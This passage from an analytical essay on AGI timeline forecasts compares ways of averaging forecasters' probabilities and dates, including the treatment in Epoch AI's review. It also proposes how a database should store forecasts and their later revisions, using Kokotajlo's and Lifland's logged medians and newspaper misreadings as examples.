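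The two averages, 25.5% and 9%, suit different assumptions about the forecasters. If one is right, the other is wrong and nobody knows which, the chance is half of 1% plus half of 50%, so 25.5% is correct. If both are informed but know different things, the one who said 1% may have strong evidence that the other lacks, and the geometric mean gives more weight to such a confident forecast. Had this person said 0.1%, the ordinary average would have fallen only to 25.05%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 3%. The geometric mean therefore works well when people choose small probabilities with care, and badly when survey respondents type "0" to mean "unlikely".

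Averaging dates gives different results again. In the next example, one forecaster spreads probability evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2036, and the other from 2036 to 2086.

| | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Second forecaster | 2041 | 2061 | 2081 |
| Average of the two dates | 2034 | 2046 | 2058 |
| Average of the two distributions | 2028 | 2036 | 2076 |

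Averaging the two forecasters' medians gives 2046. Averaging their distributions gives a median at the start of 2036, when the first forecaster's probability has reached 100% and the second's is still 0%. By 2046 the averaged probability is 60%. Averaging dates also gives a narrower range, with 24 years between the 10% and 90% dates instead of 48, so it hides much of the disagreement between the two forecasters.

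The geometric mean of odds fails on this example. Before 2036, the second forecaster's 0% makes the combined probability 0%, and after 2036, the first forecaster's 100% makes it 100%. The combined forecast would therefore give a 100% probability to the milestone arriving at the exact moment that separates the two views.

The main difficulty in averaging dates from survey answers is that a few are very late. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey in which respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075 and the mean was 2183.

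As a compromise, people who want to average dates can use the geometric mean of the waiting times. The commenter on the Samotsvety forecasts recommended this for waiting times, though not for probabilities, because they expected forecasters to be as likely to double the true waiting time as to halve it. For waits of 10 and 40 years, the geometric mean is 20 years, compared with an arithmetic mean of 25.

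For each year, Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities. Taking the median of their dates for each probability would have given the same curve, because if at least half the respondents give a 50% chance or more by 2045, then at least half put their 50% date at 2045 or earlier. He chose the median only for this convenience and calls the arithmetic mean of probabilities reasonable too.

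### How AI Impacts combines its answers

AI Impacts averages distributions. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three year-probability pairs, then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The method works well even when forecasters answer "never". The team entered these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the exact value made no difference to the analysis. If the team had taken the mean of the dates, one such answer among a thousand would have added 100,000 years to the result.

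Fitting curves to the answers and averaging them still moves the date somewhat. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, the median answer of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI became 17 years in the mean curve. In the near future, a respondent who is sure that HLMI will come within five years raises the mean curve much more than a respondent with a median of 30 years lowers it. Around the middle of the century, doubters lower the curve, which is one reason its 90% date tends to be so late.

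### Epoch AI's two medians

In Epoch's review, the weighted models had a median date of 2089 and the weighted judgments had a median of 2045. Epoch used a different method to combine the forecasts in each set. It took the arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities because each model rests on its own assumptions. The total chance of transformative AI is then the sum of each model's probability multiplied by the chance that its assumptions are right. For the judgments, Epoch used the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that the forecasters had already taken everything into account and that this method is good forecasting practice.

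The argument for the models works only if exactly one of them is right. Epoch's staff divided all their weight among five models, leaving none for the possibility that all five are wrong. Two could also both be right, since a model of when people will be able to copy a human brain in software doesn't conflict with a model of when machine learning will succeed.

Eight members of staff gave the weights. The next table lists the models with the average weight of each.

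| Model | Weight | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors: when training an AI with as much computation as nature used becomes affordable | 0.50 | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors: how likely success is after decades of failed attempts | 0.28 | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions: how often the economy has changed to a much faster mode of growth | 0.16 | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
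| Insights: what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have made | 0.03 | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation: when software copies of human brains become feasible | 0.03 | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Weighted average | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

No model has a median date near 2089. The combined curve rises from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100, about half a percentage point a year, so an error of two points in the probabilities moves the median by about four years. The curve already has an error of that size in 2030, where it gives 8% but the weighted average of the models' listed chances is about 6%. This is presumably because Epoch averaged fitted curves that don't pass exactly through the listed values.

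The weights matter much more. Two members of staff weighted the same five models, and one gave biological anchors 83% of the weight while the other gave it 14%. With the probabilities in the table, the first person's weights give a 68% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and the second's give a 33% chance. The first person's median is therefore well before 2100 and the second's is after it.

Past success can't show which weighting of the models is better, because nobody has a track record on AGI in particular, as Sarma and colleagues note of expert surveys. Epoch says its weights are a rough guide to how much its staff trusted each source and shouldn't be taken as exact probabilities.

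Epoch warned that the result for the models is sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The weighted median of the models' median dates supports this, since it falls between 2052 and 2064, at least 25 years earlier than 2089.

The combined figure for the judgments depends less on the method of averaging, because the judgments are closer together. Their chances of transformative AI by 2050 range from 40% to 63%, and both the geometric mean of odds and an ordinary weighted average give 57%. Atkinson, who updated the review with newer forecasts from Samotsvety, found much the same within that team. He fitted a gamma curve to each member's forecast and combined the curves by the geometric mean of odds, which gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. These results were close to the team's own figures, a little higher for the near and far future and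 a little lower in between.

The averaging methods alone therefore can't explain the 44-year gap between Epoch's two medians. The judges mostly expected AI sooner than the models predicted. Epoch thinks many judges were extrapolating recent progress in machine learning and giving little weight to models based on long-run historical rates.

### Combined displays in 2025 and 2026

Several websites now present forecasts from different sources together, and their rules for doing so vary widely. In a *Timeline* last updated in June 2026, jdinkla describes a dashboard by Goodheart Labs that merges questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet real money. On 23 May 2026, its combined estimate for AGI was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. jdinkla lists the platforms but not how they are weighted, and notes that the questions are worded differently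 and include markets on whether an AI will pass a Turing test, so 2031 is not the date of any single defined event.

AI Digest keeps its 125 Metaculus and Manifold forecasts separate. One series gives the chance that AGI arrives before each of many years, so readers may still be tempted to join those forecasts into a single curve. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats Manifold's markets this way. Its author thinks the curve has the right shape, rising quickly at first and more slowly after 2029.

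The dots don't always make a sensible curve. In the June 2026 version of AI Digest's page, AGI has a 57% chance of arriving before 2031, 68% before 2035, 74% before 2036 and 75% before 2037. Read as one distribution, this gives about 3% to each year from 2031 to 2034, 6% to 2035 and 1% to 2036. There is no obvious reason why 2035 should be six times as likely as 2036. If each year has its own market with its own traders, neighboring prices may be inconsistent, and even small errors in them can be large relative to the differences between them.

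An 80,000 Hours article compares five groups by the date by which each gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The dates are 2026 for the heads of AI companies, about 2032 for published AI researchers, 2027 for Metaculus, 2047 for superforecasters in 2022 and about 2029 for Samotsvety. The article's author doesn't average the dates but gives every group some weight, and concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as realistic, though many expect it much later.

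Some of these dates needed guesswork. The company heads' "two to five years" came without a probability, and the table appears to use the early end of that range as a 25% date. For Samotsvety, 80,000 Hours inferred 2029 from a 28% chance by 2030. That is a small and reasonable step, because the probability in Epoch's version of the team's forecast rises by about three points a year at that stage. The table's description of Samotsvety's definition as the same four-part one Metaculus used is more doubtful, because Epoch describes a different milestone, a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The Metaculus entry is from January 2025, although the article's text gives a 25% date of 2029 as of February 2026.

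The AI Futures Project combines forecasts from different methods rather than from different people. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have run their model separately using uplift, revenue and time horizons in turn to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. They then mix the resulting distributions, giving the most weight to uplift, which they prefer. This is the same kind of weighted average that Epoch used for models, with the advantage that every component forecasts the same milestone.

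### Reasons not to combine

An average of forecasts for different events does not forecast any one of them. Brain emulation has only 3% of the weight in Epoch's table, so it distorts that average very little. But a dashboard that gives equal weight to a Turing test and a robot that assembles model cars will produce a date between the two. If only the forecasts for the Turing test later change, the combined "AGI date" will still move.

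Copying is harder to detect, and it can change the average forecast without any new evidence about AI. Suppose one person gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and another gives it 50%, for an average of 30%. If three more people adopt the second forecast because they trust its author, the average rises to 42%.

Epoch's ten forecasts overlap in this way. Ajeya Cotra, one of the five judges, built the biological anchors model and uses it in her personal forecast. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Epoch's staff seem to have noticed the connection between Cotra's model and her forecast, since those who gave the model a high weight tended to weight her forecast highly too. Outside the review, Eli Lifland is both a leader of Samotsvety and a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would count his opinion twice.

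In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which is that people treat forecasting as a contest between short and long timelines in which they must pick a winner. He thinks they should instead spread their own probability widely. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree, even though nearly all of them have moved their dates earlier. Someone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that the others almost certainly see things less clearly, and between equals that belief is wrong about half the time.

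Ord adds that forecasters known for a particular date often have wide distributions. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which had a modal year of 2028 and a median of 2030, but an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. That interval is wider than the one from Goodheart Labs, which is meant to represent whole crowds but covers other milestones. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

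Ord accepts averaging distributions. He says readers could do a lot worse than mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose dates were much later. All three had answered the same question about remote jobs. But Ord rejects the single year that people usually take from such a mixture. Most listeners hear "four years" as "three to five years", and they start to complain when the named year passes and the predicted event hasn't happened.

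The argument is persuasive for readers who have no special reason to trust one expert over another, but weaker for those who do, such as someone who has found an error in one side's model. Its strength also depends on how much disagreement remains after accounting for differences in definition, and on how many of the experts think independently, since ten experts who follow two leaders provide only as much evidence as two experts.

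Following Ord's advice also makes forecasts harder to average later. If each forecaster has already widened their distribution to allow for the others being right, an analyst who averages these distributions counts the same disagreement twice, and the result is wider than any forecaster intended. To avoid this, the analyst would need to know what each forecaster believed before hearing from the others, and hardly any published forecasts include that information.

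## How should a forecast and its later revisions be stored?

Forecasters often can't reconstruct what they used to believe, or why. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of that year. When he wrote up the history of his forecasts for the AI Futures Project in January 2026, he had forgotten the reason, though he thought it was partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. A one-line explanation recorded in 2024 could have helped analysts judge how much he was responding to new evidence and how much to other people's opinions.

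### The fields of an entry

An entry should describe one speaker's view of one milestone at one time. Each field below prevents a particular mistake.

| Field | What goes in it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | The sentence with the date, and enough text around it to show the meaning | A paraphrase replaces what the speaker said |
| Source | The address, the place in the text or recording, and a saved copy | The original changes and nobody can check the entry |
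| Speaker | The person or group who holds the view, and separately whoever reported it | One member's date becomes the whole team's |
| Milestone | The speaker's own definition, or "not stated" | Dates for different events end up in one series |
| Statistic | Median date, modal year, another quantile, or "not stated" | Someone compares an old modal year with a new median |
| Probability | The speaker's number, or the speaker's word, such as "likely" | "It could happen by 2030" becomes a 50% forecast |
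| Date limits | The earliest and latest year that the words allow | A midpoint passes for a prediction |
| Conditions | Whatever the speaker assumes, such as no pause in AI research | A forecast whose condition failed counts as a miss |
| Kind of forecast | The speaker's own view, a model's output or a report of someone else's view | A model's date passes for its makers' opinion |
| Coder's interpretation | The coder's reading, name and rule | A guess passes for a quotation |
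| Dates | When the speaker held the view, when the source published it and when the collector recorded it | An old view looks new |
| Link | The earlier entry, the kind of change and the reason given for it | A correction looks like a change of mind |

The coder's interpretation needs its own field because it is the part most likely to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster writes "AGI is likely by 2035", and a coder takes this to mean a 70% chance and estimates a median date of 2032. If these numbers go into the probability and date fields, later users will think the forecaster gave them. If they go into a separate field, users can see that they came from the coder, and another coder who reads "likely" as 60% can add a second interpretation without changing the quotation.

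A commenter on Lifland's history suggested that forecasters adopt "words of estimative probability", a vocabulary from intelligence analysis in which terms such as "probable" stand for agreed ranges of probability. This would reduce some of the guesswork for coders, but only with forecasters who use the vocabulary.

The statistic and the probability are separate pieces of information, and a forecast can include either without the other. "2027 is the most likely year" gives a modal year but no probability, while "30% by 2040" gives a probability but no median date. Both forecasts are useful as they stand, though a coder may be tempted to fill in what is missing.

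The field for the kind of forecast matters because a model's output and a forecaster's own view can differ by years. In April 2025, two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete. A collector who recorded the model's output as Lifland's view would have put his median two or three years too early.

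Records should also distinguish "not stated" from a blank field. "Not stated" means that a coder read the source and found nothing, while a blank may mean only that nobody looked. Users counting how many forecasts come with a definition can treat "not stated" as a missing definition, but they can't assume the same of a blank.

### Three dates for one forecast

A forecast can be published long after it is made. Researchers answered the most recent AI Impacts survey in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported the results on 4 October, so a collector working from that article would have recorded the answers almost two years after the researchers gave them.

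Portfolio mentions that the data were more than 18 months old on publication. But its article opens with warnings about AI that people in the industry had made in the preceding weeks, and a hurried reader could think the forecast of 2042 was part of the same recent reaction to AI. When they answered, the respondents had seen none of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026.

The publication date shows what other people could have known. A review written in June 2026 would have had to give 2047 as the surveys' most recent forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it would be unfair to accuse its writer of overlooking the answers from 2024, which were still unpublished. Outsiders could at most have known that those answers existed. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for recent surveys, and Grace replied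 on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they came out more than a year later.

The recording date shows which forecasts the database contained at a given time. If a collector added a survey on 1 November 2026, that date explains why a chart drawn from the database in October doesn't include it.

A collector could easily record the wrong date for the 2023 survey because there are so many to choose from. The survey ran in October, but the AI Impacts page about it gives its publication date as 17 August 2023, presumably because the team set the page up in advance. The preprint came out in January 2024 and the journal version in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* then described the survey as released "this month".

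| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers answered | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Results first appeared | January 2024 | September 2026 |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| Remaining time, counted from the answers | 24 years | 18 years |
| Remaining time, counted from the latest publication | 22 years (journal, 2025) | 16 years |

Mixing survey dates with publication dates can reverse the order of the surveys. The later survey forecast HLMI five years sooner than the earlier one, but a database would show the opposite if it filed 2042 under December 2024, when the researchers gave that forecast, and 2047 under the journal's 2025 publication date.

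For many forecasts, nobody knows exactly when the speaker held the view. A recorded interview may be weeks older than its release, and an undated web page may be years old. The collector can store limits for this date too, such as "no later than 3 May 2026, when an archive saved the page".

### Keeping the old entry

When a forecaster revises a date, the collector should add a new entry linked to the old one and leave the old one unchanged. If a database had a single cell for Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI and somebody overwrote it after each announcement, the cell would have contained "December 2030" in January 2026, with no record that his date had been 2027 for about two years. If 2027 then passed without AGI, nobody could use the database to count the earlier forecast against him.

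Overwriting a forecast also makes accurate citations of it look wrong. An article from April 2025 that gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 was accurate, but a reader who checked it nine months later against an overwritten database would think the journalist had misquoted him.

Another reason to keep both entries is that collectors sometimes misclassify changes. If a collector mistakes a revision for a correction and replaces the old date, the evidence of the mistake is lost. When both entries are kept, someone can quickly fix the mistake by relabeling the link between them.

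If each revision is stored as its own entry, an average over all entries gives more weight to people who forecast often. The January 2026 history has 15 dated entries for Kokotajlo in about eight years, so he would be counted 15 times. AI Impacts avoided this in its older list by deleting predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart, which would leave one of the 15. An analyst can get the same result without deleting anything by averaging only each speaker's latest entry, which keeps the other 14 available for studying how Kokotajlo changed his mind.

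People may also copy an old entry without noticing that it is outdated. A pointer to the newer entry helps prevent this, and is the only addition the old entry needs. The AI Futures Project added such a pointer to its January 2026 post, which now begins with a note directing readers to the group's views as of April. The January dates remain below the note.

A forecast should get a new entry when the forecaster restates it, even if it hasn't changed. In January 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that his median year for AGI was still 2027. His previous entry dates from February 2024, and without the later one, a reader couldn't tell whether he had changed his forecast in the following eleven months.

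### What kind of change it was

The link between two entries should specify why the dates differ.

| Kind of change | What happened | Example | What the collector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | The forecaster's view changed | Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 | Adds an entry and links it to the old one |
| Correction | An earlier entry misreported the forecast | A table gives one man's date as his whole team's | Adds an accurate entry and marks the wrong one as withdrawn |
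| Restatement | Someone recalculated the figure from the same answers | The survey median of 2022 went from 2059 to 2060 | Adds the new figure to the same answers, with the version of the method |
| Change of milestone | The forecaster dated a different event | Kokotajlo forecast HLMI in early 2020 and a "point of no return" that November | Starts a separate series |

A revision is the only kind of change to an entry that shows the forecaster changed their mind. A withdrawn entry should stay visible, since others may have copied the wrong figure and will need to trace it.

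In 2022, the AI Impacts survey team reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote to their 2024 preprint that small changes to the code and better data cleaning had since shifted this date to 2060. The researchers' answers had not changed. One year is small compared with the spread of opinion in these surveys, but it matters for the comparison with 2016, when the date was 2061. The revision reduces the shift toward earlier dates between 2016 and 2022 from two years to one. It also increases the shift between 2022 and 2023 from twelve years to thirteen.

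Both versions are still in circulation. In October 2026, Portfolio gave 2059 for the 2022 survey, more than two years after the preprint had replaced that figure. It is unclear from the article whether the survey team had gone back to the earlier figure or somebody had taken it from an old report. The preprint itself can mislead a careful reader, because elsewhere it describes the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which works out to 2059. The difference may be only rounding, since the survey took place partway through the year. A collector can avoid the problem by storing both the date and the remaining time as published, rather than calculating one from the other.

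Outsiders can also restate forecasts. Some of the dates in Adamczewski's reanalysis of the surveys differ from the published ones. His figures should be stored beside the originals, under his name, as other calculations from the same answers.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because the team had corrected errors in its model. His new median is a revision rather than a correction, because the earlier record had reported his view accurately and his view then changed. The model's output needs its own series, which records each new date with the model version that produced it.

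A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised and corrected a forecast at the same time. The commenter first gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, and placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. In a follow-up, they said this wasn't an accurate account of their current views, which were close to Lifland's. They attributed the difference mostly to thinking more carefully and moving toward slightly later dates, and admitted that their views weren't very stable. The follow-up therefore partly corrected a poor description of the commenter's views and partly reported a change in them. A collector could label the link between the two forecasts "revision, partly correction" and quote both comments, which is more informative than choosing a single category.

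### A log of two forecasters

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 post is an unusually thorough public record of individual forecasts. Lifland wrote it to correct press reports, and it lists his and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, with quotations and sources for many of them. Lifland uses "AGI" in the post to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The table shows the basis for each of Kokotajlo's medians.

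| When he held the view | Median in the log | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | On Metaculus, a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | A 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A chance of about 50% that a "point of no return" would come by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | A later recollection |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | A later recollection of his view when he joined OpenAI |
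| December 2022 | 2027 | A remark that his timelines had become somewhat shorter since 2021 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | His median for AI able to do 99% of jobs that were then fully remote |
| January 2024 | 2027 | No quotation, but the team began drafting *AI 2027* then |
| February 2024 | 2027 | A 50% chance of AGI in about three years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | A direct statement about AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | A direct statement about AGI |
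| April 2025 | 2028 | His median for the "intelligence explosion" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A direct statement about AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "Around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | A linked forecast |

Lifland's median forecast for AGI fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. It then rose to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, and stood at January 2035 when he published the log. The 2060 figure is Karnofsky's forecast for transformative AI, a different milestone from AGI. The log uses it because Lifland had said that his timelines for transformative AI were roughly similar to Karnofsky's.

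#### Medians that nobody stated

In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040 but no median. That figure implies only that his median date, if he had one, was after 2040. Lifland writes that it "maybe means something like 2070 median?", and he qualifies the 2050 median for early 2020 in the same way. The points on Lifland's graph can't show these qualifications.

Other assumptions give other dates. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the probability reaches *p* after *n* years, the median waiting time is

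*n* × ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).

For 30% after 22 years, this is about 43 years, or 2061. For 40% after 20 years, it is about 27 years, or 2047.

| | 2018 | Early 2020 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the log | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years earlier |
| Median with a constant yearly chance | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years earlier |
| What the statement implies about the median | After 2040 | After 2040 | Unknown |
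| Chance by 2040, as stated | 30% | 40% | 10 points higher |

The last row is the best to store, because Kokotajlo gave both numbers himself. Even that comparison depends on treating "human-machine intelligence parity" and HLMI as the same event. Lifland acknowledges that the Metaculus question could resolve before TED-AI arrives, but adds that Kokotajlo took the question at the time to mean something like TED-AI. An outside coder could not have known that, which is a good reason to ask forecasters about their old statements and to mark their answers as recollections.

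#### Other milestones counted as AGI

Between early 2020 and November 2020, the log's median falls by another 20 years, from 2050 to 2030, but the milestone also changes, from HLMI to the "point of no return". If that phrase means the moment when people can no longer change the outcome, it could come before AGI, for example because competing companies can't stop, or some time after it. A forecast of one therefore doesn't limit the date of the other unless we assume which comes first.

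By the end of 2020, Kokotajlo probably did expect AGI much sooner than he had before, since he later recalled that his median in August 2021 was about 2029. But how far his median fell, and when, is uncertain. The graph shows a 20-year drop from 2050 to 2030, but he gave neither year as a median for AGI. The 2050 figure is an inference, and the 2030 figure is about something else.

The November 2023 entry is easier to interpret. TED-AI could almost certainly do 99% of fully remote jobs, but an AI that could do those jobs might still fall short of top experts. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI should therefore have been 2027 or later, and a coder could store 2027 as a lower bound.

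Lifland is stricter about his own record. In 2020, he gave 2041 on Metaculus as his median for weakly general AI, but the log lists his AGI median for that year as unknown, "probably later". If Kokotajlo's first three entries had been treated the same way, they would have no median for AGI.

#### Recollections

The log's entry for August 2021 is based on Kokotajlo's later remark that his median "was something like 2029" when he wrote a story that month. A database should list the forecast under August 2021 but use the date of the remark as the publication date, so that users know he recalled the forecast later.

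In the entries for 2022, an uncertain date makes it unclear how quickly a forecast changed. Kokotajlo recalled that his median was 2029 when he joined OpenAI "in early 2022", but Lifland wrote in a note on the next entry that Kokotajlo joined late that year. By December his median had fallen to 2027. That change could have taken most of a year if the earlier joining date is right, but it came very soon after he joined if the later one is.

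The log's figure of 2027 for December 2022 also doesn't appear in the quotation beside it, which mentions only that Kokotajlo's timelines had become somewhat shorter since 2021. The figure is probably right, because Kokotajlo wrote in a February 2025 post, quoted further down, that his median had been 2027 since 2022.

#### The middle of the year

When a forecaster names only a year, Lifland plots the middle of it, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. He explains that he does this because nobody recorded which part of the year the forecaster meant. The rule is sensible for a graph, because the error is at most half a year if the median falls in the named year. But it causes trouble when a series also contains more exact dates.

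| Forecaster | Earlier statement, as plotted | Later statement, as plotted | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August and November 2025 | End of 2029: 2030.0 | "Around 2030": 2030.5 | Half a year later |
| Lifland, November 2025 and January 2026 | 2035: 2035.5 | January 2035: 2035.0 | Half a year earlier |

Neither man necessarily changed his mind, since the end of 2029 is "around 2030" and January 2035 is in 2035. If the database stores the whole year as the range and lets whoever draws the graph calculate a midpoint, users can see that the statements in each pair are compatible.

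### How newspapers read the change

In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had moved their predictions later. The newspapers were right about the direction, since Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. But the AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the scenario's modal year, 2027, with the new model's result when every parameter was set to its median. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted.

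The size of the delay depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal year with median date | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Median date with median date | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Modal year with modal year | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |

The later modal year for Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast comes from Toby Ord's 2026 essay. Either the second or the third row can support a claim that Kokotajlo changed his mind. The first row doesn't describe a change in his beliefs, because it subtracts one statistic from a different one. It would have shown a one-year delay even if he had revised nothing.

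The same four newspapers also attributed the model's default dates to Kokotajlo. The website was using Lifland's parameters, which gave later dates, as explained in the corner of the page. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror wrongly implied that the group had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.

The group accepts some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year. The information was public, though. Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario in April 2025 under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland later said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

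Lifland is one of the scenario's main authors and had compiled the log himself, but even he remembered only vaguely which milestone the 2027 median referred to. Elsewhere in the AXRP interview, he described 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for "AGI or maybe superintelligence", then added that the superintelligence median may have been 2030, so newspaper readers could hardly be expected to keep the milestones apart.

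After the articles came out, the group switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. Both changes help new readers, but someone who checks the Guardian's article against the website today will find different dates from the ones its reporter saw. A copy of the website saved on the day of the article would show what was available to the reporter.

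Forecasters can reduce such misreadings by publishing a complete statement before anyone asks for one. After someone misinterpreted him, Scott Alexander published a list of his AI opinions on Astral Codex Ten so that he could refer people to it.

### The revision of April 2026

Three months after the newspapers reported a delay, both forecasters moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new medians for the automated coder and reports that the medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The April dates for TED-AI in the next table are the previous medians minus a year and a half.

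| Forecaster and milestone | Earlier median | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland, TED-AI | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

This update records the kind of reasons that Lifland could no longer remember for 2024. The model now used a new version of METR's time horizons, which showed faster growth and included three newly tested AI models. Both men shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Outside the model, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also continued to predict that AI research would soon be automated, but the group gave these predictions little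 weight.

Kokotajlo also lowered the model's requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the task length to one year. Dividing the task length by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, a substantial part of his total shift. If the doublings become quicker along the way, the date moves less.

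Kokotajlo's new date is a revision, though a collector could easily mistake it for a forecast of a different milestone. The definition of the automated coder has not changed, only his estimate of the skill it would take. A database that had entered "three-year tasks at 80%" as the definition would now have to start a new series, and the revision would be lost. The requirement belongs in a note on how the forecaster reached the date.

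### A record that went wrong

A table on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists "Automated Coder ≈2035" as the forecast of the whole AI Futures team. In the AI Futures Project's log, 2035 is Lifland's median for AGI, so the wiki's entry has the wrong milestone and attributes one person's forecast to the team.

The error is easy to confirm because the April update includes the earlier medians for the automated coder, which were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. Both are well before 2035, Kokotajlo's by more than five years.

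Using the entry to measure the next revision would make the mistake worse. The team would appear to have moved its date about six and a half years earlier in one update, from "≈2035" to Kokotajlo's mid-2028, although each forecaster had moved by less than two years. A correction should add one entry for Lifland's AGI median and one for each man's automated-coder median. It should also keep the old entry, marked as withdrawn, so that anyone who has already copied "2035" can find out what was wrong with it.

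### "Transformative AI by the 2030s" as an entry

Here is how a collector might store the forecast "transformative AI by the 2030s" and a later revision of it. The speaker, an economist named Ines, and all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "We'll have transformative AI by the 2030s." | "I expect transformative AI sooner than I did in March. I'd now say 50% by the end of 2034, if nobody pauses AI research." |
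| Source | Podcast, minute 41, with a saved transcript | Newsletter, third paragraph, with a saved copy |
| Speaker | Ines | Ines |
| Milestone | Transformative AI, definition not stated | Transformative AI, with a link to Open Philanthropy's definition |
| Statistic | Not stated | Median date |
| Probability | Not stated | 50% |
| Date limits | `[2026..2039]` | `2034` |
| Conditions | Not stated | No pause in AI research |
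| Kind of forecast | Own view | Own view |
| Held | 12 March 2026 | 5 September 2026 |
| Published | 2 April 2026 | 5 September 2026 |
| Recorded | 20 April 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Coder's interpretation | Read as a median date by the end of the 2030s; she may have meant before they begin | The March median was probably later than 2034 |
| Link | None | Revises entry 1; no reason given |

If a database had stored Ines's March forecast as the midpoint of the 2030s, it would show a revision of about one year, from 2035 to 2034. The entries show only that she moved her forecast by at most five years, assuming she meant a median date in March. That date was no later than 2039, and it was later than 2034 because she now expects transformative AI sooner.

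The condition may explain part of that movement. If her March date allowed for a possible pause, her date for a world without one may already have been earlier. Her definition of transformative AI may also have changed, since she didn't give one in March. The coder can ask her about both and add her answers as recollections, dated when she gave them. The limits in the March entry stay at 2026 and 2039, since nothing she said that month narrows them.

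## What does a series of revised dates show?

A forecaster's median date can move from 2036 to 2038 even if the forecaster has learned nothing except that the milestone hasn't arrived yet. Readers usually conclude from such a change that the forecaster has become more doubtful about AI. An analyst has to work out how much of the movement comes from the passing of time before using a series of dates as a history of opinions.

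### How dates move while nothing happens

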